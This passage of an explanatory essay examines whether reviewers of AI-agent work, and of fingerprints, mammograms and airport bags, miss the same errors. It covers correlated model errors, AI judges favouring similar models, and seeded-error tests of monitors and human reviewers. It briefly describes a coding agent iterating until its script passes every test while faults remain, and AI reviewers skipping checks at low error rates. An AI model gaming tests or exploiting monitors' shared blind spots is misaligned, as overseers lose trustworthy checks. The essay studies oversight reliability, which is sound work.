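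These studies show that blind checks catch typical false matches, but Mayfield's was not typical, and a blind check might still have missed it. The participants had no earlier verdict to follow, and none of them repeated a false match, whereas Massey, Wieners and Moses all did, which points towards the influence of the verdict. But the 2011 study included only 224 pairs from different people, and the 2025 study only 151. If a lookalike as close as Mayfield's print turns up once in several thousand searches, neither study is likely to have contained one.

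### When a search selects the lookalikes

Searching a database makes an examiner much more likely to encounter an innocent person whose fingerprint closely resembles the one from the crime scene. Suppose that one person in 10 million has a fingerprint similar enough to a particular crime-scene print to fool most examiners. If detectives find an innocent suspect through a witness or a phone record, the chance that the suspect's print is that similar is one in 10 million. A database of 47 million people would contain about five people with such prints, and software that works well would put them near the top of its list of candidates.

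The Inspector General observed that the software had performed exactly as intended when it returned Mayfield's print. It is designed to find the most similar prints. If the person who left the print is in the database, that person should come first. If not, the list consists entirely of innocent people whose prints are the hardest to tell apart from the culprit's.

Ken Smith, one of the seven outside experts, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes by certified examiners. He told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. His account fits the arithmetic, but it is one person's recollection and doesn't include the share of all identifications that came from searches.

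Automation bias, or excessive trust in software, is a different problem. Green didn't particularly trust the computer's ranking, since he passed over the three candidates above Mayfield and searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The Inspector General rejected the idea that automation bias had caused the error. Telling examiners to be more sceptical of the software would leave much of the danger in place, because a search changes which cases they see and can therefore mislead even people who don't trust it at all.

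The danger should increase as databases grow, but Hicklin and colleagues found no rise in false matches with the FBI's newer system, which can find closer lookalikes. They suggest that the precautions some agencies have adopted for such searches may be working.

Face recognition software and a human witness can also make the same mistake when both rely on the same image. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. The police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked out Williams. Her choice seemed to confirm the match, but she was comparing the photographs with the same video, so whatever resemblance misled the software was likely to mislead her as well.

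An eyewitness has information that face recognition software lacks, but may still choose the lookalike it suggests. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after face recognition software suggested her as a match and the victim picked out her photograph. She was eight months pregnant, and the police had no report that the suspect was pregnant. An honest witness who looks through a row of photographs for the most familiar face is repeating the software's search on a smaller scale, and can make the same mistake.

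In a 2024 legal settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a witness picking that person from a lineup held directly after such a result. They need other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time, which helps because a lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have been near the shop.

A coding agent can select misleading cases too. If it rewrites the deletion script until the code passes every test, any remaining faults will be ones the tests cannot detect. Two colleagues who read the test results will both see a perfect score, even if neither knows that the other has approved the script. Comparing the list of accounts with the payment records is a better check, because the agent did not use those records to decide when the script was finished.

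## Can AI reviewers add independence, or do they remove it?

A team that worries a perfect test score will sway both colleagues reviewing the deletion script could ask an AI to review it as well. The AI has no deadline and has not already approved the plan. But it may be the same model that wrote the script, or the assistant that both colleagues consult before they decide, so how much independence it adds depends on how the team uses it.

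### Several people with the same assistant

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faulty scripts, and a new AI assistant misses only 5%. If the reviewers' errors are independent, only 0.1% of faulty scripts get past all three. If they all simply follow the assistant, each reviewer's miss rate falls to 5%, but they all miss the same scripts, so the team's miss rate rises fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%.

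Real reviewers are rarely that independent. In the earlier example with many obvious errors and a few hard ones, three reviewers together missed 5.5%, so they would have done slightly better by following an assistant that missed 5%. A shared tool does the most harm when reviewers would otherwise make different errors.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, tested the effect at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first of two experiments, 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans judged whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. An AI helped some of them during a training workshop, some while they judged the scans, some both times and some never. The researchers then calculated how often committees of three trainees would have been right by majority vote.

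| When the AI helped | One trainee right | Committee right | Committee right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While judging scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, shared errors lowered the committees' performance by 5.1 percentage points. AI help while judging the scans reduced this loss to 2.3 points, but AI help only during training increased it to 6.4, perhaps because the trainees had all learned from the same annotated examples.

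The trainees often overruled the AI, so they didn't become copies of it. The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans, and trainees who had its help while judging rejected those wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. They knew it could be wrong, and it gave them a probability and measurements of the suspicious spot. Since the trainees made very similar mistakes on their own, the AI removed more shared errors than it added. However, five AI errors are not many, and the committees were hypothetical. Experienced radiologists may also make more varied errors than trainees, so they could lose more independence by using the AI.

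Other experiments show how a shared tool can spread its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified cases with an AI that made a systematic error. Those who weren't warned tended to learn the AI's way of classifying and make the same error themselves. In one of the three experiments, a warning made people less likely to repeat the error when they later worked alone, but did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while using the AI. A second reviewer who has worked with the assistant for months may therefore share its mistakes even when they don't consult it.

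People's ideas, like their errors, can converge. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes a Wharton study in which people who used ChatGPT for research had stronger ideas individually, but groups of them tended to arrive at similar ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such an effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts did not move towards the AI models' answers any more than the true outcomes would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the second set of forecasts came from early 2023, when few forecasters can have been in the habit of using AI.

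### One AI checking another

A natural precaution is to have another company's model review the agent's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how different such models are, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

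| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get two different opinions.

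These percentages show that when two models get the same question wrong, the result often looks like confirmation. They don't measure how often this shared failure happens, which matters more at a checkpoint, where two reviewers who pass a faulty script have both failed, whatever their reasons.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong.

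Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this favouritism more precisely. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so simple agreement exaggerates how alike they are. The researchers corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

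Expected agreement is how much two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. CAPA is 0 for such a pair and rises towards 1 as two models' answers converge. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine AI judges then marked written answers from 39 models. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this was deserved, because accurate models resemble good judges, but controlling for accuracy still left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, one Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. If code review works similarly, an AI reviewer will be most lenient towards agents that resemble it.

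Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. Spiro suggests that models may converge because they learn from much of the same text and then get similar training on human feedback, but neither study tested the cause.

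These models are now well out of date, so newer measurements matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, the ρ of the earlier formulas, was 0.39. With k judges, the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

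k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Mixing model families hardly reduced the correlation between the models' errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

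Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on such tasks. That comparison favours people, because their majority view defined the right answer. But the nine models were still worth only about two votes on another test with fixed answers, so the choice of answer key doesn't explain their low figure.

Spiro reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Kohli's figures are a better guide for reviewers because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. A surprising event therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, and two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

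*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. The programs often failed on the same inputs, and majority voting produced less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent. Combining programs from different models worked better than combining several from one model, but no combination beat the best single model. Like Knight and Leveson's experiment, the study tested writing programs, not reviewing them.

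Giving each AI reviewer different material may do more for independence than using models from different developers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that agents given separate evidence avoid herding and revise their views more substantially than agents that all receive the same evidence.

### One family that builds, defends and tests

Increasingly, one family of models writes a program, reviews it for security weaknesses and then tries to break into it. Ghanem calls these roles builder, defender and breaker, and argues that they share blind spots. A model tends to write a flaw when the flawed code looks normal given its training. For the same reason, it is unlikely to flag that code in review or to write a test that exposes the flaw. Two companies with separate staff and budgets can have the same problem if they license the same model. They can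 also share flaws through the tools, instructions and reference documents they give it.

Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found security weaknesses in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same coding errors across models. But nobody has measured whether the same flaws survive all three roles, and Ghanem presents the claim that they do as a hypothesis.

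AI systems can find flaws without human help. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, they found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities made for the contest and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source software. But the competition didn't test whether a model catches mistakes made by models from its own family. Anthropic's test of auto mode didn't either, because researchers had inserted the dangerous commands. Auto mode may do worse on mistakes that the agent makes by itself.

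Conventional software tools can provide an independent check for some flaws. A program that detects memory errors by fixed rules did not learn from the same text as the agent, so its results don't depend on what the agent learned to treat as normal code. But it only checks code against its stated rules, so it would not flag the one-year login rule.

### A person and an AI on the same case

People and AI systems learn very differently, so they may make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Physicians and models combined were more accurate than either alone.

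The errors were still far from independent. Physicians included the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did noticeably worse on the cases the models missed. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), which compared 18 models with 40 people, likewise found that errors were less similar in mixed groups than in groups of models, but that members of mixed groups still tended to make errors together.

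As models improve, people have fewer errors to catch. Zöller's study compared physicians with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 of 40 cases right, and most of the physicians also got the other four wrong. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that simply combining their judgements improved on the AI's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

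These gains are small partly because they are measured by average accuracy, where a person's mistaken objection cancels out a correct one. At a checkpoint where any objection stops the work, catching errors on 8.9% of items would be very valuable, although each mistaken objection would cause a delay.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested a combination of radiologists and AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two readers or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

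Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
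| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are the trial's closest measure of errors that every reviewer missed, although some were probably not visible at the time of screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The true difference could range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Screening with AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

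Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that a well-tested AI can replace the second radiologist on most mammograms. It is weaker evidence that radiologists and the AI miss different cancers. The radiologists saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of choosing which mammograms needed a second reader.

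The arrangement also lets one AI error weaken two layers. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and that radiologist may have no mark drawing attention to the tumour. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as the older version's 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader.

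*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which kept the AI's judgement separate from the radiologists'. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had been concerned. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. It saves less work than MASAI's arrangement, but a low AI score can't reduce the number of human readers.

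### Keeping the two judgements apart

An AI can copy a person's judgment as easily as the reverse. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that answered either before or after them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the AI repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The figures come from only 58 sampled cases, but the difference is very large. Blind review therefore needs to hide the clinician's and the AI's answers from each other until both have answered.

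Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used existing data on more than 41,000 human decisions to simulate a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI judged each case without seeing each other's answer and a second person broke any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

But the method was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, still chose it 53% of the time. People who received the AI's advice after making a correct judgement kept their answer 80% of the time. The method did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and tie-breakers were much more likely than advised people to choose its answer when it was right. A checkpoint is meant to catch the AI's mistakes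 in the other 23%. A team could keep the separate judgements but investigate disagreements instead of using a tie-breaker, so that nobody can outvote a correct objection.

### A reviewer that never tires

An AI reviewer doesn't lose concentration at the end of a night shift or skip a check because a colleague will look later. These are advantages over the people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

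AI reviewers do have other kinds of lapses. Amoei and colleagues cite studies in which medical models changed their answers when the same information came in a different order, or gave different answers to identical questions. Ghanem cites a test in which trivial changes to the names in a program reversed GPT-4's verdict on the program's security about one time in six. Running the reviewer again can catch some of these lapses, as a second look did for fingerprint examiners, but it can't catch a misjudgement the reviewer makes every time.

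A consistent misjudgement also affects everyone who uses the model. Suppose 100 companies each have a human reviewer, and one reviewer in ten would accept the one-year login rule. About ten companies would delete the wrong accounts. If all 100 use the same AI reviewer and it accepts the rule, all 100 will delete them. Over many kinds of error, the AI may miss no more than people do, but each error it misses will get through at every company that uses it.

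Using a variety of models only partly prevents this. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error.

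A widespread flaw is at least easier to correct. Once somebody notices it, a single update can fix every copy, whereas the ten human reviewers would each have to learn about their mistake separately. But an update can also introduce a new flaw into every copy at once.

### When an AI reviewer helps and when it does harm

The table shows what can happen when a team adds an AI reviewer to a person who, working alone, misses 10% of errors. It assumes that the person acts on every problem the AI flags.

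| Arrangement | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| The person works alone | 10% |
| An AI that misses 20% works separately, with a correlation of 0.3 | 5.6% |
| The same AI answers first, and the person misses 60% of the errors it passes | 12% |
| An AI that misses 5% answers first, and the person approves everything it passes | 5% |

In the second row, an AI that is only half as good as the person still prevents nearly half of the person's misses. In the third row, the same AI does harm because its approval makes the person less careful. With these miss rates, the AI makes things worse whenever the person misses more than half of the errors that the AI passes.

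The last row shows why a very accurate AI can improve safety even if people stop checking. But the team then has only one working reviewer, and nobody is likely to notice if an update makes the AI worse.

The calculation changes when the AI replaces a human reviewer. Two people who each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3, together miss 3.7%. Replacing one of them with the AI in the second row would raise that to 5.6%. An AI substitute has to make up for its weaknesses by being more accurate or by missing different errors. If it comes from the same model family as the agent, the relevant miss rate is its rate on the agent's own mistakes.

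An AI can also help a human reviewer without giving a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that showing people an AI assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence as they checked facts led them to rely on it too much. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

An AI reviewer that reads only the deletion script and its plan will probably find that they match, as the developer did. It would be more useful to give a different model the original request and the payment records, but not the plan, and ask it which customers have left. The colleague from billing should also make a list before seeing the AI's, and the script should not run until somebody has explained every difference between the two lists.

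## How can anyone tell whether reviewers are independent?

If the colleague's list of accounts matches the AI's exactly, the team will probably run the script. The lists may match because both are right, or because the colleague and the AI worked from the same faulty payment records.

Two reviewers can agree more often while catching fewer faults between them. If they each miss 10% of faulty scripts independently, they will disagree about some of those scripts. If they always miss the same 10%, they agree on every script, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Agreement on ordinary work is even less informative, because most of that work is sound. Two people who approve everything without reading it never disagree, and nearly all their approvals are correct.

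To learn whether two reviewers miss the same errors, somebody has to know where the errors are.

### Measuring with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that someone places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose a team mixes 200 faulty scripts into its ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard that stops them from running. Two reviewers each judge all 200 without seeing the other's verdict.

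| | Second reviewer catches it | Second reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches it | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| First reviewer misses it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Each reviewer misses 20 scripts, or 10%. If the reviewers were independent, the second would also miss 10% of the 20 that got past the first, which is 2. The second actually misses 12 of those 20, or 60%. The correlation formula from earlier gives about 0.56, slightly above THERP's high level of dependence.

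Independent reviewers would almost never have 12 joint misses when the expected number is 2, so these reviewers clearly share a weakness. The 60% is less certain because it comes from only 20 scripts. Its 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%.

The team needs to record each reviewer's verdict before the reviewers talk to each other, because it can't fill in the table from the final decision alone. It should also look at different kinds of error separately, as Ghanem recommends.

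Reviewers who rarely see the same script can still take part. The team can give each seeded error to several people at different times and note what share of them miss it. That share estimates θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model, which the team can use to calculate how often two of these people would both miss an error. This method detects errors that are hard for everyone, but not a colleague's influence or an outage that makes both reviewers rush.

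### Capture-recapture

Writing 200 realistic faulty scripts is a lot of work, and the real errors that reviewers find might serve instead. Biologists count animals with a method called capture-recapture, which seems suited to this. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the marked animals probably make up about a tenth of the population. Researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

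The errors that the first reviewer finds are the marked animals. If the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the 200 errors in the table had been real ones, and nobody knew how many there were. Each reviewer found 180, and 172 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 180 × 180 / 172, or about 188. The two reviewers found 188 between them, so a team relying on the formula would conclude that almost no errors were left, although 12 remained.

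Capture-recapture goes wrong here because it assumes the reviewers are independent. If they had been, 162 errors would have been on both lists, and the estimate would have been exactly 200. When reviewers share a weakness, their lists overlap more, so the formula underestimates how many errors remain. Capture-recapture therefore can't be used to test whether reviewers are independent.

This can happen even when the reviewers don't influence each other. In the earlier example with many obvious errors and a few hard ones, two reviewers working separately would find about 932 of the 1,000 errors, and the formula would give an estimated total of about 934.

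*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections of requirements documents. They tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, for two reviewers, it takes the total number of errors found and adds half the number that only one reviewer found. Here that gives 188 + 8 = 196, which is closer to the truth. But if both reviewers had found the same 188 errors, it would have added nothing.

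The method is still useful as a warning. If the estimate of remaining errors is high, the team should inspect the work again, but they shouldn't treat a low estimate as a reason to stop.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

A few hundred seeded errors can expose a strong dependence, as in the table, but showing that reviewers almost never fail together takes thousands. If the joint miss rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n seeded errors would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that its joint miss rate is below 0.1%, a team therefore needs about 3,000 seeded errors with no joint miss. If one joint miss occurs, the team needs about 4,750 seeded errors in total.

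| Joint miss rate the team wants to rule out | Seeded errors required, with no joint miss | Total cases, if 5% contain a seeded error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 600,000 |

At five minutes a check, 3,000 seeded errors would take each reviewer 250 hours. The first reviewer has to check all 3,000, but the team can give the second only the errors that the first missed. If the first misses 10%, the second gets 300 and has to catch all of them.

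Few software teams will collect this much data. Most could discover that their reviewers often fail together, but could not prove that this happens only once in a thousand times.

### Threat images at airports

Airports do have the numbers, because they use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they notice something suspicious, and the system then shows whether the threat was a test. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and factory inspectors.

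In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. They asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. About 100 tests per screener were enough at first for rough comparisons. They recommend a stricter standard for decisions that affect someone's job. The strictest standard they considered required between 357 and 728 tests in six months, while the average screener saw 345.

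The tests became less informative over time because screeners caught more of the projected threats, so their scores bunched near the top. The screeners may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the images, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items, and screeners found these in 79% of 1,184 attempts. Screeners who did well on projected threats also did better on the real items, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats, so the scores overstate how well they detect real items. Seeded errors may likewise be better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real errors they miss.

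The system doesn't measure independence, because it records only one screener's response to each test image. The airport could partly measure it by comparing responses across screeners, since many of them see the same stored threats. If nearly everyone misses a particular knife, a second screener would probably miss it too.

### Test cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, plants complete fake cases among its analysts' real ones. Staff from a separate quality division invent a crime, prepare the evidence and submit it through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 test cases between 2015 and 2018, all satisfactorily. The laboratory aimed for test cases to make up about 5% of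 its casework.

Analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests. Sometimes the handwriting on a form was too neat to be a police officer's. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold one, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess, so analysts have a reason to report their suspicions. Without the reward, the laboratory might have thought its tests more convincing than they were.

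"Satisfactorily" has a narrow meaning here. In one drug case, someone had ticked a box on the form to request a fingerprint examination as well. The supervisor was supposed to look for the tick, and the analyst was supposed to check that the supervisor had acted on it. Both missed it. Seeded errors should reveal exactly this kind of joint miss, but the case counted as satisfactory because the analyst identified the drug correctly. The laboratory responded by having a third person look for the tick. If the box is easy to overlook, redesigning the form might help more.

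In 8 of 40 cases where a second firearms examiner carried out a blind review, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss them, so the second examiner was not just confirming the first one's work.

Later results from the same section show how easily an organisation can lose this information. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 test cases in which examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly excluded a gun. On 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite answer, they called the evidence inconclusive, which the laboratory doesn't count as an error. But the results record only conclusions that two examiners had agreed on, so they can't show how often the second examiner corrected the first, or how often both were unsure about the same bullet.

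The fingerprint tests exposed a shared cause of errors. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from a US research centre for forensic statistics, covers 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints although the right person was in the database. The search software had put that person on the examiner's list in only two of these instances. The software caused nearly all of the misses, and a second examiner with the same list would have repeated them. A test that gave both examiners the matching pair of prints at the start would not have revealed the problem.

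### When seeded errors mislead

A test's result depends heavily on how hard the seeded errors are to catch. In Houston, examiners missed the right person for 28% of the clearest prints and 52% of the poorest, so a laboratory could nearly halve its measured miss rate by testing with the clearest prints instead of the poorest.

The difficulty of seeded errors also distorts the measured correlation. If a team writes 200 seeded errors that are all about equally hard, its reviewers may look independent because there are no especially hard errors for them to miss together. The same reviewers could often fail together on real errors, which vary much more in difficulty. The seeded errors therefore need to vary in difficulty about as much as real ones do, and the best guide to that range is a collection of real errors that earlier reviewers missed.

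It isn't always clear what counts as an error. When Turan had AI models with different personalities label 125 agent actions, the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. A team can avoid disagreement by seeding only actions that everyone considers dangerous, but those are probably the easiest to catch.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate 600 projected threats. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic in some way, for example because an object was too big for the shoe that supposedly contained it. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who presses the button and learns that the bag contains no test image may wrongly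 assume that it contains no threat.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which helps reviewers notice them, since people miss a larger share of rare targets. This is a benefit if the seeding is permanent. If a team seeds errors for one month and then stops, that month's results will overstate the share of errors reviewers catch during the rest of the year.

AI reviewers can respond even more sharply to error rates. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model checked drafts containing seeded errors. The prompt stated the error rate, the burden of looking something up and the harm of letting an error through. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile, about 4.5%. If seeding raised the stated rate from 2% to 6%, the test would measure diligence that the reviewer lacks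 in normal use. The results don't apply directly to people, who seldom know the error rate.

The hardest problem is that nobody can seed an error they haven't thought of. A team that understood why the one-year login rule was dangerous could write test scripts containing that rule, but it would also have corrected the plan.

Ghanem proposes a partial check on independence. A team measures how often a reviewer misses the agent's own flaws, then divides that rate by how often the reviewer misses flaws that someone else seeded. If a colleague misses 30% of the agent's own flaws and 10% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test has greatly understated how often the colleague misses the agent's flaws. A ratio of 1 indicates that the reviewer is independent of the agent. The team has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, and it can include only flaws that somebody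 eventually found.

### Signs that don't require seeded errors

Organisations already record many things that might reveal whether a review is real, and review time is the easiest to collect. Someone who approves 400 lines of code in ten seconds hasn't read them. A long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, since the page may have been open while the reviewer was away. Faster work isn't always worse, as the English screening readers showed.

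Another sign is the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that a reviewer rejects. Ghanem suggests comparing it with the machine's measured error rate, because a person who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs isn't really reviewing it. The comparison requires many decisions. If the machine is wrong one time in 200, there is an 8% chance that 500 proposals contain no errors, and even a perfect reviewer would then reject none. A reviewer can also match the error rate while rejecting the wrong proposals.

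*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers escalate cases and report near misses, and whether they could have changed the outcome. It calls the alternative "fictional human oversight".

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

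Order effects are more informative, and a team can measure them without knowing the right answers. It can randomly choose whether the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, then compare how often the two agree in each case. If agreement is clearly higher when the verdict is visible, the second reviewer is following the first. The team can also vary who answers first, as researchers did with clinicians and an AI. If the order makes no difference, the reviewers probably aren't copying each other, but they could still be relying on the same misleading summary.

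Finally, an organisation can examine errors discovered after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for a sample of AI-written work, what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with that review, and when any defects surfaced. Defects found after two people have approved the work are real errors that both reviewers missed, rather than artificial, seeded ones. However, this method leaves out shared misses that nobody has noticed.

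### Attempts to measure oversight of AI

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a seeded-error test of people supervising an agent. But each tester worked alone, so it couldn't show whether two reviewers would miss the same commands.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI by seeding failures into AI agents' work. Its report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who come after those monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

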